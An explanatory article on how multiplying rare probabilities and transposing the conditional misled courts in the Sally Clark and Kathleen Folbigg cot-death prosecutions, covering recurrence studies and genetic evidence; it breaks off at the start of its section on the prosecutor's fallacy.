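# Independence assumptions and the prosecutor's fallacy in inferring intent from repeated accidents

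## What was the jury told in the Sally Clark case, and why was the conviction quashed?

When several rare misfortunes befall one person, people tend to multiply the small chances together and conclude that somebody meant them to happen. The arithmetic can be wrong, and people can draw the wrong conclusion even when it is right. Much of the careful work on both problems comes from criminal trials, especially trials of parents and nurses after several deaths. The same inference is tempting when one AI model repeatedly causes the same kind of trouble.

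In the best-known case, an English jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Among much other evidence at the 1999 trial, the jurors had heard that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Clark was convicted that November and spent more than three years in prison. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *R v Clark* (2003), explains why the court quashed the convictions and records the trial evidence in detail.

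### Two deaths in Wilmslow

Clark lived in Wilmslow, Cheshire, with her husband Stephen, who was also a solicitor. Their first son, Christopher, died on the evening of 13 December 1996, aged 11 weeks, while his father was at an office party. Alan Williams, the Home Office pathologist who did the post-mortem, noted some bruises and a small split inside the upper lip, which he attributed to the attempts to revive the baby. He recorded the cause of death as an infection of the lower respiratory tract. The authorities treated the death as sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, meaning a sudden infant death that remains unexplained after full investigation.

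Harry arrived three weeks early on 29 November 1997. His parents received advice from the Care of Next Infant programme, a scheme for families who have already had a cot death. He died on 26 January 1998, at 8 weeks. Both parents were at home, but Stephen Clark had left the room to make up a bottle, and his wife was alone with Harry when he became unwell. This time Williams thought he saw signs of shaking. That led him to re-examine the samples he had kept from Christopher, and he decided that Christopher's death had also been unnatural, with evidence suggestive of smothering. He changed his view before anyone had calculated the probability of two cot deaths in one family. Police arrested both parents in February 1998, but only the mother stood trial.

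### Where 1 in 73 million came from

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. The probability of drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards is 1/4. A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A given that B is true. For example, the probability that a passer-by is carrying an umbrella is much higher given that it is raining than on a day picked at random. Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two throws of a die are independent because a six on the first throw doesn't change the probability of any result on the second.

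The chance that two events A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B|A). If the events are independent, P(B|A) equals P(B), so you can multiply their separate probabilities. For example, the chance of rolling two sixes in a row is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36.

The prosecution took its number from a report, then about to come out, by a government-funded research team, the Confidential Enquiry into Stillbirths and Deaths in Infancy (CESDI). The statistician Philip Dawid, in *Sally Clark Appeal*, the expert statement he wrote for her defence, set out how the team worked. They studied five regions of the country between February 1993 and March 1996, with around 470,000 live births and 363 deaths that they classed as SIDS. They compared 325 of the dead babies with four others each, born at about the same time, and looked for what set the families apart. Three factors that doctors could know before the birth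 predicted SIDS best: a smoker in the household, no waged income, and a mother under 27 for whom this was not the first child. The lawyer Vincent Scheurer, in *Convicted on Statistics?* (2009), reproduced the resulting rates, which include these:

| Families | SIDS deaths per live birth |
|---|---|
| All families in the study | 1 in 1,303 |
| All three factors present | 1 in 214 |
| Two factors | 1 in 596 |
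| One factor | 1 in 1,616 |
| None of the factors | 1 in 8,543 |

Nobody smoked in the Clark household, both parents had professions, and Clark was over 26. That put the family in the bottom row.

Professor Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician who was then writing the preface to the CESDI report, took the jury through this. Prosecuting counsel asked him whether the report gave the risk of two such deaths in one family by chance. Meadow answered that you multiply 1 in 8,543 by 1 in 8,543 to get about 1 in 73 million, and said he thought the report gave this figure. He added that with some 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, it would happen about once in a hundred years. Counsel then asked whether there were suspicious features in these two deaths on top of the 1 in 73 million, and Meadow said he believed so.

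Under cross-examination he described backing an 80 to 1 outsider in the Grand National, Britain's annual steeplechase, and winning four years running. It was "the same with these deaths", he told the jury. The arithmetic was loose, because four wins at 1 in 80 come to about 1 in 41 million. But the comparison was memorable, and it assumed that the deaths were independent, like races run in different years, even though the two brothers shared parents and a home.

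The starting figure of 1 in 8,543 was itself unreliable. The CESDI report did not show how the team had calculated it, so Dawid worked backwards and guessed that it might rest on as few as four SIDS babies from families with none of the factors, though he called his numbers speculative. On that guess, the true rate could plausibly be nearly three times as high, and squaring the higher rate gives about 1 in 9 million. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the statistician Peter Green added that the researchers had picked the three factors from the same data that they used to estimate the rates, a practice known to produce biased results. He also objected that the "once in a hundred years" claim combined the 1 in 73 million, which applied only to families that resembled the Clarks, with the 700,000 births in all families.

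The jury did hear some objections. Professor Jem Berry, a paediatric pathologist who gave evidence for the defence, was one of the four editors of the CESDI study, and he said that simply squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. But the jurors did not see the text around the table, and Meadow did not mention two caveats in it. The CESDI study said that it had not allowed for other factors that might run in families, and that after a second SIDS death it would be wrong to assume maltreatment was always the cause.

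The trial judge, Mr Justice Harrison, told the jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", and that one SIDS death in a family does not rule out another. He did not tell them to disregard the figure.

### The medical evidence

The Crown had medical evidence as well as a statistic. No one had seen either boy being harmed or noticed an injury on him while he was alive, so the case depended mainly on how doctors interpreted the post-mortem evidence, and they disagreed about nearly all of it.

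| Finding | The Crown's doctors | The defence's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher: small marks on the arms and legs | Bruises, too recent for hospital staff to have seen them | Perhaps changes after death; Williams never cut into one to check |
| Christopher: split inside the upper lip | A sign of smothering, unlikely to come from resuscitation | Resuscitation was a possible cause, though an unlikely one |
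| Christopher: old and fresh blood in the lungs | A warning sign of earlier smothering | The old blood might have come from a nosebleed some ten days before, when he was alone with his father |
| Harry: bleeding in and around the eyes | Signs of shaking or asphyxia | The bleeding in the retinas came from a badly prepared slide; some of the rest may have come from the dissection |
| Harry: blood and swelling at the spinal cord | More than one episode of shaking | A misread photograph; the old blood fitted a birth injury better |
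| Harry: a healed rib fracture and a dislocated rib | Earlier abuse | Nobody had confirmed the fracture, and the dislocation probably happened after death |

Two of the Crown's own experts weakened parts of its case before the jury retired. Professor Michael Green accepted shortly before the trial that the retinal bleeding had to be discounted completely. The neuropathologist Dr Smith saw no tears in Harry's brain that had clearly happened before death, although Williams had reported some.

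Meadow thought that neither boy had died naturally. Williams was sure that shaking had killed Harry, but in cross-examination he said only that smothering was a "possibility" in Christopher's death. Green and another Crown witness, Dr Keeling, were suspicious of both deaths but would still have recorded both causes as "unascertained". The defence witnesses mostly agreed that the causes were unascertained, but they did not clear Clark of suspicion. Berry found the pinpoint haemorrhages in Harry's eyelid and the possible rib fracture worrying, and his colleague Dr Rushton spoke of features that caused very great concern.

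The doctors on both sides also largely agreed that Harry's was not a true SIDS death. That makes the prominence of the 1 in 73 million figure rather strange, since it was calculated for two SIDS deaths. The calculation left out the possibility that a baby died of a natural disease the pathologist failed to find.

The prosecution also argued from coincidence without statistics, listing seven similarities between the deaths. The boys were about the same age, Clark found both unconscious in the bedroom (both, on the Crown's account, in a bouncy chair), both collapsed at about half past nine in the evening after a good feed, she was alone with each, and her husband was either away or about to go away. The other two similarities were signs of earlier abuse and signs of recent injury. The Court of Appeal in 2003 gave little weight to most of this. Babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks,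 and they spend most of that time with their mothers. The good feed was doubtful in Harry's case, because he had vomited and Williams's report recorded no evidence of a recent meal. The judges thought that only the signs of injury could count towards guilt, and for those the jury depended heavily on Williams.

On 9 November 1999 the jury convicted Clark on both counts by 10 to 2, and she received a life sentence.

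### The appeal that failed and the appeal that succeeded

Criticism of the number began almost immediately. In *Conviction by mathematical error?*, a short piece in the *British Medical Journal*, Stephen Watkins (2000) granted that nobody could know whether the jury would have acquitted without the number, but argued that such a prominent error made the conviction unsafe.

The judges dismissed Clark's first appeal on 2 October 2000. They accepted that the figure did not help to decide whether two deaths that had already happened were natural, and called it "merely a distraction". They were less concerned about the squaring. They said the jury had heard Berry's objection, and the number of noughts hardly mattered to the Crown's broad point that repeated SIDS deaths are very unusual. They considered the rest of the evidence "overwhelming". According to Scheurer, they said that without any legal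 error the only proper verdict would still have been guilty.

A set of laboratory results changed the case. On the day of Harry's post-mortem, Williams sent samples for testing, and the laboratory grew the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from several of them, including the cerebrospinal fluid, the normally sterile liquid around the brain and spinal cord. Williams told neither the lawyers nor the other doctors. When the jurors asked during the trial whether there were blood tests for Harry, the Crown recalled Williams to answer, and he still did not mention the results. They were found among hospital records after the first appeal had failed. In July 2002 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, the body that refers possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, sent the case to the Court of Appeal.

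The appeal judges heard one expert from each side. Professor Morris, for Clark, thought an overwhelming staphylococcal infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. He pointed to white blood cells and a raised protein level in the fluid, which suggested that Harry's body had begun to fight the infection while he was alive. Dr Klein, for the Crown, said the findings did not fit anything he had seen. He would have suspected contamination of the sample, and he thought an injury might have caused the white cells. The judges found the two experts equally impressive.

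An English appeal court faced with new evidence asks whether it might reasonably have affected the jury's decision to convict, so the judges did not have to choose between the conflicting medical opinions. Morris's opinion plainly might have affected the decision, which made the verdict on Harry unsafe. The judges also quashed the verdict on Christopher, because they doubted very much that any jury could have been sure about his death on the evidence about him alone. Clark was released on 29 January 2003, and the judges published their full reasons on 11 April. They said that, with the medical evidence so divided, it would take a great deal to persuade them that any jury could properly be sure of murder, but they did not rule that Harry died of an infection.

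The Court of Appeal therefore quashed the convictions because of the undisclosed microbiology, which it said was enough to decide the appeal. The judges also commented on the statistics, though they had heard only brief argument and no statistical witness. They thought it very likely that 1 in 73 million "grossly overstates" the rarity of two such deaths. They observed that if the figure were right, the programme that had advised the Clarks after Christopher's death would be wasted effort, because it would be guarding against something that practically never happens. They suspected that the Grand National comparison may have had a major effect on the jury despite the judge's warning. They said that if the statistical point had been fully argued, they would "in all probability" have treated it as a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

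The judges said only that they would probably have reversed the conviction on the statistics alone, a question they did not need to decide. People often overstate this. Scheurer, for example, writes that the judges said they would have reversed it on that ground.

Clark never recovered from what had happened to her. She died in March 2007, aged 42, of acute alcohol intoxication.

### Meadow's law and what happened to Meadow

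Meadow is also known for Meadow's law, which holds that one sudden infant death is a tragedy, two are suspicious and three are murder until proved otherwise. He made it famous but seems not to have invented it. Another paediatrician, David Southall, told Times Higher Education that it came from *Forensic Pathology*, a 1989 textbook by the American pathologists Dominic and Vincent DiMaio. Their version was a little different. They held that a second SIDS death is improbable but possible, and that the mother should have the benefit of the doubt. They thought a third was impossible, so a third death must be homicide. They gave this as their opinion and offered no data for it.

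Clark had lost two children. Under the DiMaios' rule she should have had the benefit of the doubt, and even under Meadow's maxim the deaths were only suspicious. The Court of Appeal quoted Meadow's statistical testimony at some length, and the maxim does not appear in it. The figure of 1 in 73 million, rather than the maxim, made two deaths look like proof.

Clark's father complained about Meadow to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 a GMC panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered that he be struck off the medical register. He appealed, and in February 2006 the High Court overturned both the finding and the penalty. *Disgraced Meadow reinstated by judge* (Roberts, 2006) reported that Mr Justice Collins held that Meadow had given "honest, albeit mistaken, evidence". Collins also held that expert witnesses have some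 immunity from disciplinary proceedings over what they say in court. That ruling worried the government enough for the Attorney General to intervene when the GMC appealed.

The Court of Appeal ruled on that appeal in October 2006. The Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006) records that the judges rejected the immunity, so regulators can discipline experts for their evidence. However, they agreed with Collins, by two to one, that Meadow had not been guilty of serious professional misconduct. Sir Anthony Clarke, the senior judge of the three, dissented on misconduct. The court's judgment, *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), notes that the GMC had by then stopped seeking Meadow's removal from the register.

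Williams fared worse. According to the High Court's judgment in *Williams v General Medical Council* (2007), a GMC panel found him guilty of serious professional misconduct in June 2005 but cleared him of bad faith. The panel barred him from Home Office and coroners' cases for three years.

### What the statisticians objected to

In October 2001, when Clark had lost her first appeal and few people knew of the laboratory results, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) had already taken the unusual step of issuing a public statement about the case. It objected to squaring the probability of one SIDS death, which assumed without any evidence that SIDS deaths within a family are independent. It also objected that some newspapers had read the result as the chance that the two deaths were accidental, a serious error of logic known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

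## Why can the chances of two deaths in one family not simply be multiplied?

Squaring 1 in 8,543 is correct only if losing one baby to SIDS leaves a family's risk with the next unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society thought this unlikely, but some eminent paediatricians thought it was true. The disagreement matters because, with events this rare, even a barely measurable link between the two deaths can change the answer tenfold.

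### A very small correlation

Let A be the death of the first baby from SIDS and B the death of the second. The chance of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Meadow got his figure by using the ordinary risk, P(B), in place of P(B|A), the risk to the second baby given that the first has died.

Correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how much difference that makes. It is a number from -1 to 1 for how far two events tend to occur together, and independent events have a correlation of 0. When both events have the same probability p, the definition is

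ρ = (P(A and B) - p²) / (p(1 - p))

The top is the gap between the true joint probability and the squared one. The bottom scales that gap so that ρ comes to 1 when neither event ever happens without the other. Rearranging gives

P(A and B) = p² + ρp(1 - p)

Suppose p = 1/8,543 and ρ is 0.001, a value that people in most fields would round to zero. The first term is the familiar 1 in 73 million, and the second is much larger, at about 1 in 8.5 million. Their sum is about 1 in 7.6 million, nearly ten times the first term alone.

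This happens because p² shrinks much faster than p. Dividing the formula by p gives the risk to the second baby, P(B|A) = p + ρ(1 - p), so a correlation of 0.001 adds roughly 1 in 1,000 to that risk. An addition of that size would barely change the odds of a coin toss, but it raises a baby's risk from 1 in 8,543 to about 1 in 900. Even a correlation of 0.00012 would double the risk, so anyone defending the figure of 1 in 73 million has to know that the correlation is smaller than that.

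Multiplying can also understate the joint chance by far more than it can overstate it. The true chance can be at most 1 in 73 million below the calculated figure of 1 in 73 million if the second baby is safer than the first, but it can be as high as 1 in 8,543 if the second baby is in more danger.

### Hidden risk groups

If some families are at higher risk than others, two deaths in the same family are correlated even when the first does not cause the second.

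Suppose each family has its own risk, q, that a baby will die of SIDS, and that within any one family the deaths are independent. A family's chance of losing two babies is then q², and multiplying is perfectly correct. But somebody who doesn't know each family's q has to work with averages, and the average of q² isn't the square of the average:

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance measures how widely the families' risks, q, spread around their average. It can't be negative, so the average of q² is always at least the square of the average of q, and the two are equal only if every family has the same risk. Statisticians use the term heterogeneity for differences in underlying risk that a single average rate hides.

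In an invented example, a million families have two babies each and face an average risk of 1 in 1,300, close to the CESDI study's overall rate. If 1% of the families face a risk of 1 in 50, the other 99% must face a risk of about 1 in 1,740 to keep the average the same.

| Families | Number | Lose the first baby | Lose both babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (1 in 50) | 10,000 | 200 | 4 |
| Everyone else (about 1 in 1,740) | 990,000 | 569 | 0.33 |
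| All | 1,000,000 | 769 | 4.33 |

Squaring the 1 in 1,300 chance of one death gives about 0.6 double deaths per million families. The actual figure is 4.33, about seven times as many. Of those million families, 769 lose a first baby, and their risk of losing the second is about 1 in 180, rather than the 1 in 1,300 that multiplying assumes.

Families who have lost a first baby are more likely than others to be high-risk, even though the death itself didn't raise any family's risk. High-risk families are 1% of the population but 26% of those who have lost a first baby, and they suffer more than nine in ten of the double deaths.

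Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, made the same kind of calculation with four real risk groups from the CESDI study, families with none, one, two or all three of its risk factors. They assumed that families kept their risk factors from one baby to the next and that, within each group, a first death did not change the chance of a second. In a hypothetical population of 100 million births, with the factors as common as in the CESDI study, the model gave 102 second deaths. Of these, 84 were in families with two or three factors, who made up only 18% of the population. The risk of a second death after a first was 1 in 679, about twice the model's rate for first deaths. When they made the risk factors more or less common, this risk ranged from 1 in 456 to 1 in 1,046.

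Smoking, poverty and young motherhood are enough to make SIDS deaths correlated across the population. Meadow squared the rate for the group with none of these three factors, not the population average. Starting from that group was reasonable, and it removes the correlation that the three factors produce, but not the correlation from shared causes that the researchers hadn't measured. The model used by Campbell and colleagues can't estimate the effect of those causes, because it assumes that deaths are independent within each group. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that other risk factors may exist and that nobody can quantify the extra risk for a particular family.

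An unmeasured cause could be very rare and still matter a great deal. In a made-up example, 1 in 100,000 of these low-risk families has a parent with a gene that passes to half the children and kills half of those who inherit it. Each child in such a family has a 1 in 4 chance of dying from it. The gene would account for only about 2% of the SIDS deaths among low-risk families, and a study the size of CESDI would be very unlikely to detect it. Yet double deaths among low-risk families would happen at a rate of about 1 in 1.6 million, about 47 times the squared figure. The example shows why independence most needs checking in families with no known risk factors. Their ordinary risk is so low that almost any shared cause would account for most of the double deaths.

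### Was independence a defensible assumption?

In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, the philosopher Sesardic (2007) offered a serious defence of Meadow's squaring. He pointed out that multiplying the two probabilities is correct if SIDS deaths within a family are independent. He argued that whether they are independent is a medical question for paediatricians, and that statisticians had accused Meadow of an elementary error without asking whether he had reasons for his assumption.

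Meadow apparently had reasons for treating the deaths as independent. He had written in 1997 that SIDS didn't seem to involve specific genetic factors, so there was "no reason to expect recurrence within a family". Sesardic found that others had reached similar conclusions. A 16-year study in Washington state concluded that bereaved parents faced virtually the same risk as other families of the same size with mothers of the same age. A Norwegian study of more than 800,000 children found no significant increase in risk for later siblings. The American Academy of Pediatrics said in 2001 that the risk was "not likely increased", and the DiMaios' textbook said that siblings had the same risk as anyone else. The editor of a leading paediatric journal said that murder runs in families but SIDS does not.

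Sesardic also responded to the society's suggestion that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second death more likely. He argued that parents who have lost a baby will probably take extreme care of the next one. They may give up smoking, follow medical advice strictly and hardly ever leave the child alone, which should make a second death less likely. Without data, he said, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

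He also argued that even if one SIDS death in a family made another more likely, a fourfold increase was about the most one could believe. The main studies that found an increase put it at 1.9, 3.7, 4.8 and 6 times, but he thought some of them had counted hidden murders as SIDS. A fourfold increase would change 1 in 73 million to 1 in 18 million, and he doubted that this was "very much less incriminating", as the society had suggested the true figure might be.

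Sesardic is right that the question is empirical and that Meadow's belief was respectable among paediatricians at the time. The society had no estimate of the correlation either. But the quotations don't support squaring the probability of a single death as well as they seem to.

Most findings of "no significant increase" come from doctors deciding what to tell anxious parents. For that purpose, risks of 1 in 900 and 1 in 8,543 are both small, and it is sensible to call either "not significantly increased", but choosing one over the other changes the result of the multiplication nearly tenfold. Sesardic, for example, quotes the Washington study as evidence that the risk is virtually unchanged, and two pages later lists it as having found a 1.9-fold increase. A study may also find no significant increase because it was too small to detect one. Second deaths are so rare that a researcher may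 expect only one or two even in a whole country's records, and with so few, a threefold increase can easily be mistaken for chance.

The lopsidedness described above weakens the argument from parents' precautions. The squared figure would be right only if the protective effect of extra care almost exactly cancelled the effect of shared causes. Nor is it a fair compromise when you don't know whether the risk rises or falls. If you thought the risk to the second baby was equally likely to halve or to rise tenfold, your estimate of the joint chance should be more than five times the squared figure.

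The figure of 1 in 18 million applies an increase in risk measured in the general population to a group whose risk is far below average. The true increase in that group could be smaller, because families with no known risk factors have no smoking or poverty to raise the risk for both children. It could also be much larger, as in the example of the rare gene. None of the studies Sesardic cites for the increase looked separately at families like the Clarks.

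In 1999 a paediatrician could defend the view that SIDS rarely recurs, but it was much less defensible to give a jury the figure of 1 in 73 million without saying that it depended on a disputed assumption.

### What the counts of second deaths show

Researchers had been counting second deaths since well before the trial. The report of the 2019 New South Wales judicial inquiry into the convictions of Kathleen Folbigg, an Australian mother of four, summarises many of their studies. Norwegian data published in 1984 gave a SIDS risk of 1.3 per 1,000 births in general and 5.6 per 1,000 for the next sibling after a SIDS death. A 1988 paper by Susan Beal and a colleague put the rate among siblings at 21.2 per 1,000, ten times what they expected. They also thought the increase was concentrated in a few families, which is the pattern one would expect from hidden risk groups. The risk was less than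 twice the expected rate for 92% of bereaved families and much higher for the remaining 8%.

The estimate that the public heard during Clark's imprisonment came from Ray Hill, a Salford University mathematician who had reanalysed the CESDI data. *Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce, 2002), an article for an online mathematics magazine, reported Hill's conclusion that siblings of SIDS victims were 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die of SIDS. That makes the risk after a first death between 1 in 60 and 1 in 130. Joyce took 1 in 100 as a round figure and multiplied it by the general rate of 1 in 1,303 to get about 1 in 130,000 for a double cot death.

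Hill's earlier estimate was probably too high. Joyce calculated that it implied about five such families a year in England and Wales. The charity Joyce cited in support heard of only one or two a year, although it may not have heard of every case. Hill lowered the estimate to 5 to 10 times in a 2004 paper.

Three later studies followed real siblings. *Repeat sudden unexpected and unexplained infant deaths* (Carpenter, Waite and colleagues, 2005) studied babies in the Care of Next Infant (CONI) programme, which had advised the Clarks. *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy* (Garstang, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) studied CONI babies born from 2000 to 2015. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died* (Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues, 2023) used Denmark's national registers, which cover every birth and death and so don't depend on parents volunteering.

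| Source | Data | Increase after a first death |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, as reported by Joyce | Reanalysis of the CESDI study | 10 to 22 times |
| Hill's 2004 paper, as reported by the Folbigg Inquiry | Estimate for a second sibling | 5 to 10 times |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 57 deaths from all causes among 6,373 CONI babies | At least 5.7 times |
| Garstang and colleagues | 29 unexpected deaths among 6,608 CONI babies | About 10 times |
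| Glinge and colleagues | 8 SIDS deaths among 2,384 younger siblings | 4.3 times |

All the estimates are well above 1, but they don't all measure the same thing, and there are reasons to discount some of them.

The tenfold figure from Garstang and colleagues is the easiest to correct. They found that 3.93 babies per 1,000 died unexpectedly after an earlier unexpected death in the family, including deaths that investigators later explained. Of the 29 deaths, 15 remained unexplained, 6 were accidental suffocations (a parent rolling onto a baby, for example), 4 had medical causes and 4 were homicides or probable homicides. The comparison rates, 0.43 per 1,000 births in 2006 and 0.31 in 2016, cover only unexplained deaths. The CONI rate for unexplained deaths is 2.27 per 1,000, which is between five and seven times the comparison rates.

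The figures from Carpenter and colleagues depend on how they classified the deaths, which was bitterly disputed. In 46 families a baby in the programme died unexpectedly, and they judged 40 of these deaths natural and 6 probable homicides. Critics said that many of the cases were too unclear to classify as one or the other. According to the Folbigg Inquiry, the paediatrician Christopher Bacon and a colleague reviewed the deaths that the team had called natural and considered 43% probably natural, 13% probably unnatural and 43% undetermined. The journalist Jonathan Gornall claimed in the *British Medical Journal* that the team had reclassified deaths which one of its members, the pathologist John Emery, had regarded before his death as unnatural or indeterminate. The team denied this. In their published reply, *Special report adds nothing new, say paper authors*, they added that risk factors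 in a family can't even suggest homicide unless one knows how common those factors are in all the relevant groups.

The dispute was mostly about how many of the mothers had killed their children, but it also affects the estimated correlation between deaths in the same family, because any murders wrongly counted as natural deaths make SIDS look more likely to recur than it is.

Bacon was also the lead author of a review of the eight studies of recurrence published since 1970, which had found increases in risk of between 1.7 and 10.1 times. Patient Care's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* reports that the reviewers found all eight flawed, mostly in ways that would exaggerate the risk. Only one had partly attempted to test for inherited diseases, only one had partly attempted to rule out covert homicide, and none had compared bereaved families with others at similar risk. The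 reviewers still thought that a second death was probably more likely than a first, even for families in the same risk group, but said that nobody could quantify the increase and that it was almost certainly smaller than most of the studies suggested.

Of these flaws, the missing comparison matters most for the Clark case. If poor families who smoke lose more babies, researchers who compare them with everybody will find recurrence even if a first death gives no further information about the risk of a second. Campbell and colleagues tested whether this could explain the whole pattern by applying their model to the CONI families that Carpenter's team had studied. Those families had 18 second SIDS deaths. When the families were assumed to have high rates of smoking, unemployment and young motherhood, the model predicted 14, with a plausible range of 7 to 21. On that assumption, known risk factors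 could account for nearly all the second deaths.

But this is a weak test, because they didn't know how many of the CONI families had each risk factor. They chose the high-risk version of the model because the earlier study had described the families with double deaths as having many such factors. If the risk factors were only as common as in the CESDI study, the paper's prediction is 5 deaths (range 2 to 11), although the model's rate of 1 in 679 would give about 9. Both numbers are well below 18. Campbell and colleagues thought that the slight shortfall even in the high-risk version was a sign of risk factors that nobody had yet identified.

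The Danish study by Glinge and colleagues, which covered nearly 2.7 million births between 1978 and 2016, comes closest to a fair comparison. At the ordinary rate of SIDS, about two deaths would be expected among the 2,384 younger siblings of infants who had died of it, but there were eight. Adjusting for the mother's age and education lowered the siblings' rate from 4.3 times the ordinary rate to 3.5 times, so these two differences between families explain only a little of the increase. But the study didn't adjust for smoking, and with only eight deaths, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.75 to 7 times.

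The researchers also could not separate the effects of genes and environment. SIDS still occurs in prosperous families where nobody smokes, which they take as a sign that genes play some part. They cite estimates that harmful variants in genes for the heart's ion channels account for 5% to 15% of SIDS deaths. Not all of these variants would recur in siblings, because some arise for the first time in the child rather than being inherited from a parent.

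The CONI records show that some families had shared causes of death. Two families each lost two babies to accidental suffocation. One family lost three babies to SIDS, and all three had similar malformations in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, which may indicate a genetic syndrome. The records also bear on Sesardic's argument about precautions. A third of the babies who died in the programme were sleeping with an adult in hazardous conditions, and 47% of the mothers who didn't lose another baby had smoked while pregnant. Some parents turned to alcohol or drugs after the first death. Many bereaved parents surely take great care, but it would be unwise to calculate a probability by assuming that they all do.

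Together, the counts rule out independence across the population as a whole. A family that has lost one baby to SIDS has perhaps four to seven times the average risk of losing another, though each of these estimates is shaky. Known risk factors explain some, and possibly most, of that increase. A family with none of those factors probably still has a higher risk than average, but nobody has measured how much higher. So there is no correct figure to replace 1 in 73 million. A fourfold increase would make the chance of two deaths about 1 in 18 million, a tenfold increase would make it about 1 in 7 million, and an inherited heart condition in the family could make it far higher than either.

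### Kathleen Folbigg

Kathleen Folbigg's four children died in New South Wales between 1989 and 1999. Caleb was 19 days old, Patrick eight months, Sarah ten months and Laura eighteen months. In 2003 a jury convicted her of Caleb's manslaughter and the murder of the other three. There were no witnesses and no physical signs of smothering. The prosecution relied on diary entries that seemed to incriminate her, and on the unlikelihood of four such deaths in one family.

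At the trial, the argument from coincidence relied on the experience of medical experts. The prosecution asked several of them whether they knew of any family in which three or more children had died suddenly of natural causes. None did, although Professor Berry added that this was "not to say they don't exist". Professor Byard said he had never heard of four children in one family dying suddenly from four different natural causes. Dr Cooper thought an inherited link in SIDS extremely improbable.

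An expert can truthfully say "I have never seen it" about almost anything this rare. The literature did contain a few reports of families with several infant deaths, including a 1986 report of five consecutive siblings whose deaths doctors had attributed to SIDS. Berry knew of some old reports but thought they hadn't stood up to scrutiny. The evidence also made it easy for the jury to treat the four deaths as separate strokes of bad luck, when nobody had yet looked for a cause the children might have shared. In 2003 the technology for a proper search hardly existed.

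*Infanticide vs. inherited cardiac arrhythmias* (Brohus, Arsov and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2019 search of DNA from Folbigg and all four children, some of it taken from the blood-spot cards that hospitals keep for newborns. Folbigg and both of her daughters had a previously unrecorded variant in CALM2, a gene for calmodulin. This protein senses calcium in heart cells and helps to close the channels that let calcium through. If the channels close late, the heart can fall into a fatal rhythm.

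A new variant might be harmless, so Brohus and colleagues tested the Folbigg variant in the laboratory. It did similar damage to a variant from another family, in which one child had died suddenly and another had suffered a cardiac arrest. That family's variant changed the same position in the same protein, calmodulin, but was in a different gene. The calmodulin altered by the Folbigg variant bound calcium less well, attached less firmly to two of the heart's calcium channels and was slow to shut them. Both girls had also had infections shortly before they died. Laura had an inflamed heart muscle and had been taking pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that stimulates the heart. The team thought that these might have set off the fatal rhythm, and called the variant a "reasonable explanation" for the girls' deaths.

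Laboratory work of this kind can show that a variant is dangerous, but not what caused a particular death twenty years earlier. Folbigg carries the variant herself and is alive, with normal heart tests, though she has fainted repeatedly since childhood. Her survival and normal tests are weak evidence against the genetic explanation, since about one in seven people in the international register of such variants has never had symptoms.

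Neither boy had the CALM2 variant. Each had two rare variants in another gene, BSN, and mice that lack this gene develop severe epilepsy, which kills half of them within six months. Patrick had epilepsy, so the BSN variants may help explain his death, but the team said only that they needed further investigation. The genetic evidence therefore provides a well-supported possible cause for two of the deaths, a tentative one for Patrick's, and very little to explain the death of Caleb, who had a floppy larynx and difficulty breathing from birth.

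Even so, the variant greatly weakens the argument from coincidence. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Once we know that Folbigg is a carrier, it is unsurprising that two of her four children were too, and the two girls' deaths can no longer be treated as independent. The argument against her relied on all four deaths being inexplicable together.

The 2019 inquiry ended before the team had finished its laboratory tests, and the judge who led it had no reasonable doubt of Folbigg's guilt. A second inquiry considered the new results and found reasonable doubt because the children "could have died from natural causes or a genetic mutation", as Reuters summarised the finding. It did not establish what had killed each child. Folbigg was pardoned on 5 June 2023, after twenty years in prison, and the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed her convictions that December.

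*Genetic Basis of Brugada Syndrome*, a 2025 review of an inherited heart disorder that often kills people in their sleep, describes further tests of the CALM2 variant. In these tests, the variant weakened calmodulin's binding to the heart's sodium channel more than 50-fold, which gives it another possible way of disturbing the heartbeat. The role of such variants in the disorder is still unclear, according to the review, and the result bears only on the girls' deaths.

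In August 2025 the state government offered Folbigg A$2 million in compensation. In written answers published by the NSW Parliament (2025), the state's Attorney General said that he made the decision on 5 August and that the material he considered is confidential. Barrett Peters (2025), in *Kathleen Folbigg speaks out against 'insulting' $2 million compensation payment*, reported that Folbigg called the sum a "lowball" offer and promised to keep fighting.

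## What does the rarity of an accident say about guilt?

The jury could not have worked out how likely Sally Clark was to be innocent from the chance of two SIDS deaths alone, even if that figure had been accurate. In his statement for her first appeal, Dawid called this by far the more important of the two problems with the 1 in 73 million figure, although most of the public criticism was about the squaring.

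Meadow's figure was an estimate of P(evidence | innocent), the probability that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies if nobody harmed them. The jurors needed P(innocent | evidence), the probability that nobody had harmed the babies, given that both had died. The prosecutor's fallacy is treating the first probability as if it were the second. Statisticians also call it transposing the conditional, because it swaps the terms on either side of the bar.

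The two probabilities can differ greatly. Dawid (2004), in *Statistics and the Law*, illustrates the difference with measles. Nearly everyone with measles has spots, but a person with spots may well have something else.

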